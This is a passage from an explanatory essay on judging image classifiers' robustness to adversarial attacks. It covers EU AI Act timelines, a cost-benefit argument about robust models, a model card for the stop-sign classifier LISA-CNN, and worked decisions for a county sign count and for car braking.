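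These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and law enforcement. It postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Even then, the rules will not cover many sign classifiers. Cars come under Section B of Annex I, so Articles 13 and 15 do not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules for AI safety components. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". Under its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health,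 safety or property, and systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience do not count. A tool that counts road signs for a maintenance budget would therefore probably not be high-risk, and its buyer could not rely on the Act when asking for attack results.

### Do most firms need a robust model?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most firms do not need robust models. Such models cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, while attacks on most firms are rare and often preventable by other means.

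Their calculation starts with an ordinary model of accuracy A and a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

z = p · A

If an ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, a robust model is worth using only if it loses no more than 0.95 points of accuracy. It must therefore be at least 94.05 per cent accurate, even before counting the cost of training it. Few robust image classifiers come that close to an ordinary model of the same design.

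Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training adds 100 to more than 1,000 times the normal amount of computation. That seems high, since adversarial training with ten steps of PGD takes only about eleven times the normal amount. Their discussion of cheaper protections is more convincing. A firm can require users to register before they submit inputs, retrain its model regularly so that old attacks stop working, or have people check a random sample of the answers. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. In-person registration or a fingerprint check would have made that fraud much harder, even if the face model remained easy to fool.

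*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, urges researchers to consider the resources an attack requires. Its evidence includes phishing pages with cropped, masked or blurred images. A firm facing attackers who use such simple tricks may gain more from testing its classifier against them than from a high robust accuracy at 8/255.

The main weakness of the break-even example is its assumption that all errors cost the same, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even share of attacks becomes

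p = z / ( k · (A − z) + z )

Suppose the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and the robust one 90. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when more than 5.3 per cent of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about one input in 1,800. Both figures assume the robust model is also 90 per cent accurate under attack. If it gets only 60 per cent right, which is closer to what the best ImageNet models achieve, the second threshold rises to about one in 1,200. In this example, the threshold therefore depends much more on how harmful a successful attack is than on the exact robust accuracy.

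A firm would find it hard to show that attacks make up fewer than one in 1,800 inputs. For 95 per cent confidence, people would have to check about 5,400 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, and they would have to be able to recognise one. The result would also describe only past inputs. Once somebody publishes a method that works, as happened with Cylance, the rate can rise suddenly.

Raff and colleagues class white-box evasion as impractical because few attackers know a model's parameters. They class grey-box and black-box evasion as realistic, and see robustness as an important defence in those cases. But anyone can download the parameters of an open model from Hugging Face. If a firm uses one unchanged, anyone who guesses which model it is can mount a white-box attack.

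They make exceptions too, recommending robust models for governments, banks, other high-value targets and companies that supply models to others. In the Cylance case, they consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies, because attackers could obtain and study the product. Model suppliers also write model cards, so even on this sceptical view, the developer of a commercially successful model should have attack results to put on the card.

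The case against robust models is convincing for a tool that only a firm's own staff use, but much weaker for a camera on a public road, where nobody can control who puts things in front of it.

### A card for LISA-CNN

LISA-CNN, the main target of the stop-sign stickers, is older than the model card. The published results are enough to write one for it, with an added row for attacks:

| Section | Entry |
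|---|---|
| Model details | Small convolutional network, built for research on physical attacks |
| Intended use | Assigning a cropped photograph of a US road sign to one of 17 classes |
| Out-of-scope uses | Finding signs in a scene; recognising the other 30 kinds of sign in the LISA collection; controlling a vehicle |
| Factors | Relevant: distance, angle, light, weather, dirt, speed and cropping. Tested one by one on a real stop sign: distance and angle |
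| Data | 4,597 pictures, at most 500 of each class, resized to 32 by 32 pixels |
| Results without an attack | 91% of test pictures correct; a clean stop sign recognised in all 15 lab photographs |
| Results under attack | White-box stickers on a stop sign gave the attacker's chosen answer in all 15 lab photographs and 84.8% of sampled video frames |
| Caveats | A person cropped the road photographs; no tests in rain or darkness, or on partly blocked signs |

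Without the row for attacks, a reader would see a modest but usable classifier and not know that a few stickers could make it misclassify a stop sign.

A user can turn such a card into a decision in five steps:

1. Match the task to the tested scope. Compare the classes, cameras, conditions and surrounding system on the card with those of the task, and write down every difference.
2. Name the likely attacker and the cost of an error. Consider what this person wants, knows and can change, and what a wrong answer would cost.
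3. Look for attack results. They help only if this attacker could make the same kind of perturbation and the testers used a strong attack.
4. Test what is missing, starting with the gap where a failure would do the most harm.
5. Accept, restrict or refuse. A restriction can limit the conditions in which the model runs, or what people and software may do with its answers.

If the model is not accurate enough without an attack, the user can reject it at the first step and skip the rest.

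### Counting signs for a road inventory

Suppose a county has 10,000 cropped photographs of its road signs and wants to count the signs of each kind. This is close to LISA-CNN's intended use, but the county's camera is not the one that took the training pictures, and its roads will have signs outside the 17 classes. The classifier would label any such sign as one of the 17, so someone has to remove those photographs first.

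At 91 per cent accuracy, about 900 of the 10,000 labels would be wrong. Those errors might lead to ordering too many yield signs and too few stop signs, which is a nuisance but not a danger. Hardly anyone has a reason to attack the count. A contractor paid for each sign might want to inflate it, but submitting the same photograph twice would be easier than fooling the classifier. The stickers described on the card do fool it, but an attacker would have to put them on hundreds of signs to change the totals noticeably.

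The missing evidence is therefore ordinary accuracy on the county's own photographs. Staff could label a random sample of 400 and compare their labels with the classifier's. If 364 match, the accuracy is 91 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 88 to 94. The sample also shows which signs the classifier confuses, so staff can correct the totals. It includes graffiti and faded paint about as often as they occur on the county's roads.

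If the sample turns out well, the county can use LISA-CNN for the totals, but a person should look at the photograph before the county concludes that a particular junction has no stop sign.

### Braking a car

A carmaker would have to reject LISA-CNN for deciding when to brake. The card covers cropped photographs, while a car needs a system that finds the sign, follows it from frame to frame and brakes in time, in all weather and at normal road speeds. An error rate of 9 per cent on ordinary test pictures is also far too high when a missed stop sign can cause a collision. The attack results are a further reason to reject the model, but the card's scope and error rate would be enough without them.

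Attack results matter more when a classifier does well on ordinary photographs. Suppose another classifier gets 99.9 per cent of ordinary sign photographs right, and its card gives a robust accuracy of 70 per cent against pixel changes of up to 8/255. The likely attacker is someone at the roadside with stickers, a poster or a projector, who cannot edit pixels in the car's computer. The 70 per cent figure shows that the developers took attacks seriously, but it is little help in predicting how a sticker would affect the classifier.

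The carmaker would have to run the missing tests on the whole system. Testers would design stickers and fake signs to fool that system, then drive past them at different speeds, by day and at night. For comparison, they would also drive past clean signs and signs with random stickers. Because an attacker may buy the same car and take it apart, some testers should have full access to the model.

If some attacks still succeed, the carmaker may be able to restrict how the car uses the classifier instead of rejecting it. For example, the car could store known stop signs on a map and slow down at those junctions even when the classifier finds no sign, which would make hiding a sign much less effective. To limit the harm from fake signs, the car could require a second source of evidence, such as a junction on the map, before braking hard for a sign on a motorway.

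These restrictions create new gaps. For example, a map may not include a temporary stop sign at roadworks, so the car would again depend on the classifier alone. The carmaker would need attack tests for that situation too. If the results were poor, the car should hand control to the driver before reaching the roadworks.
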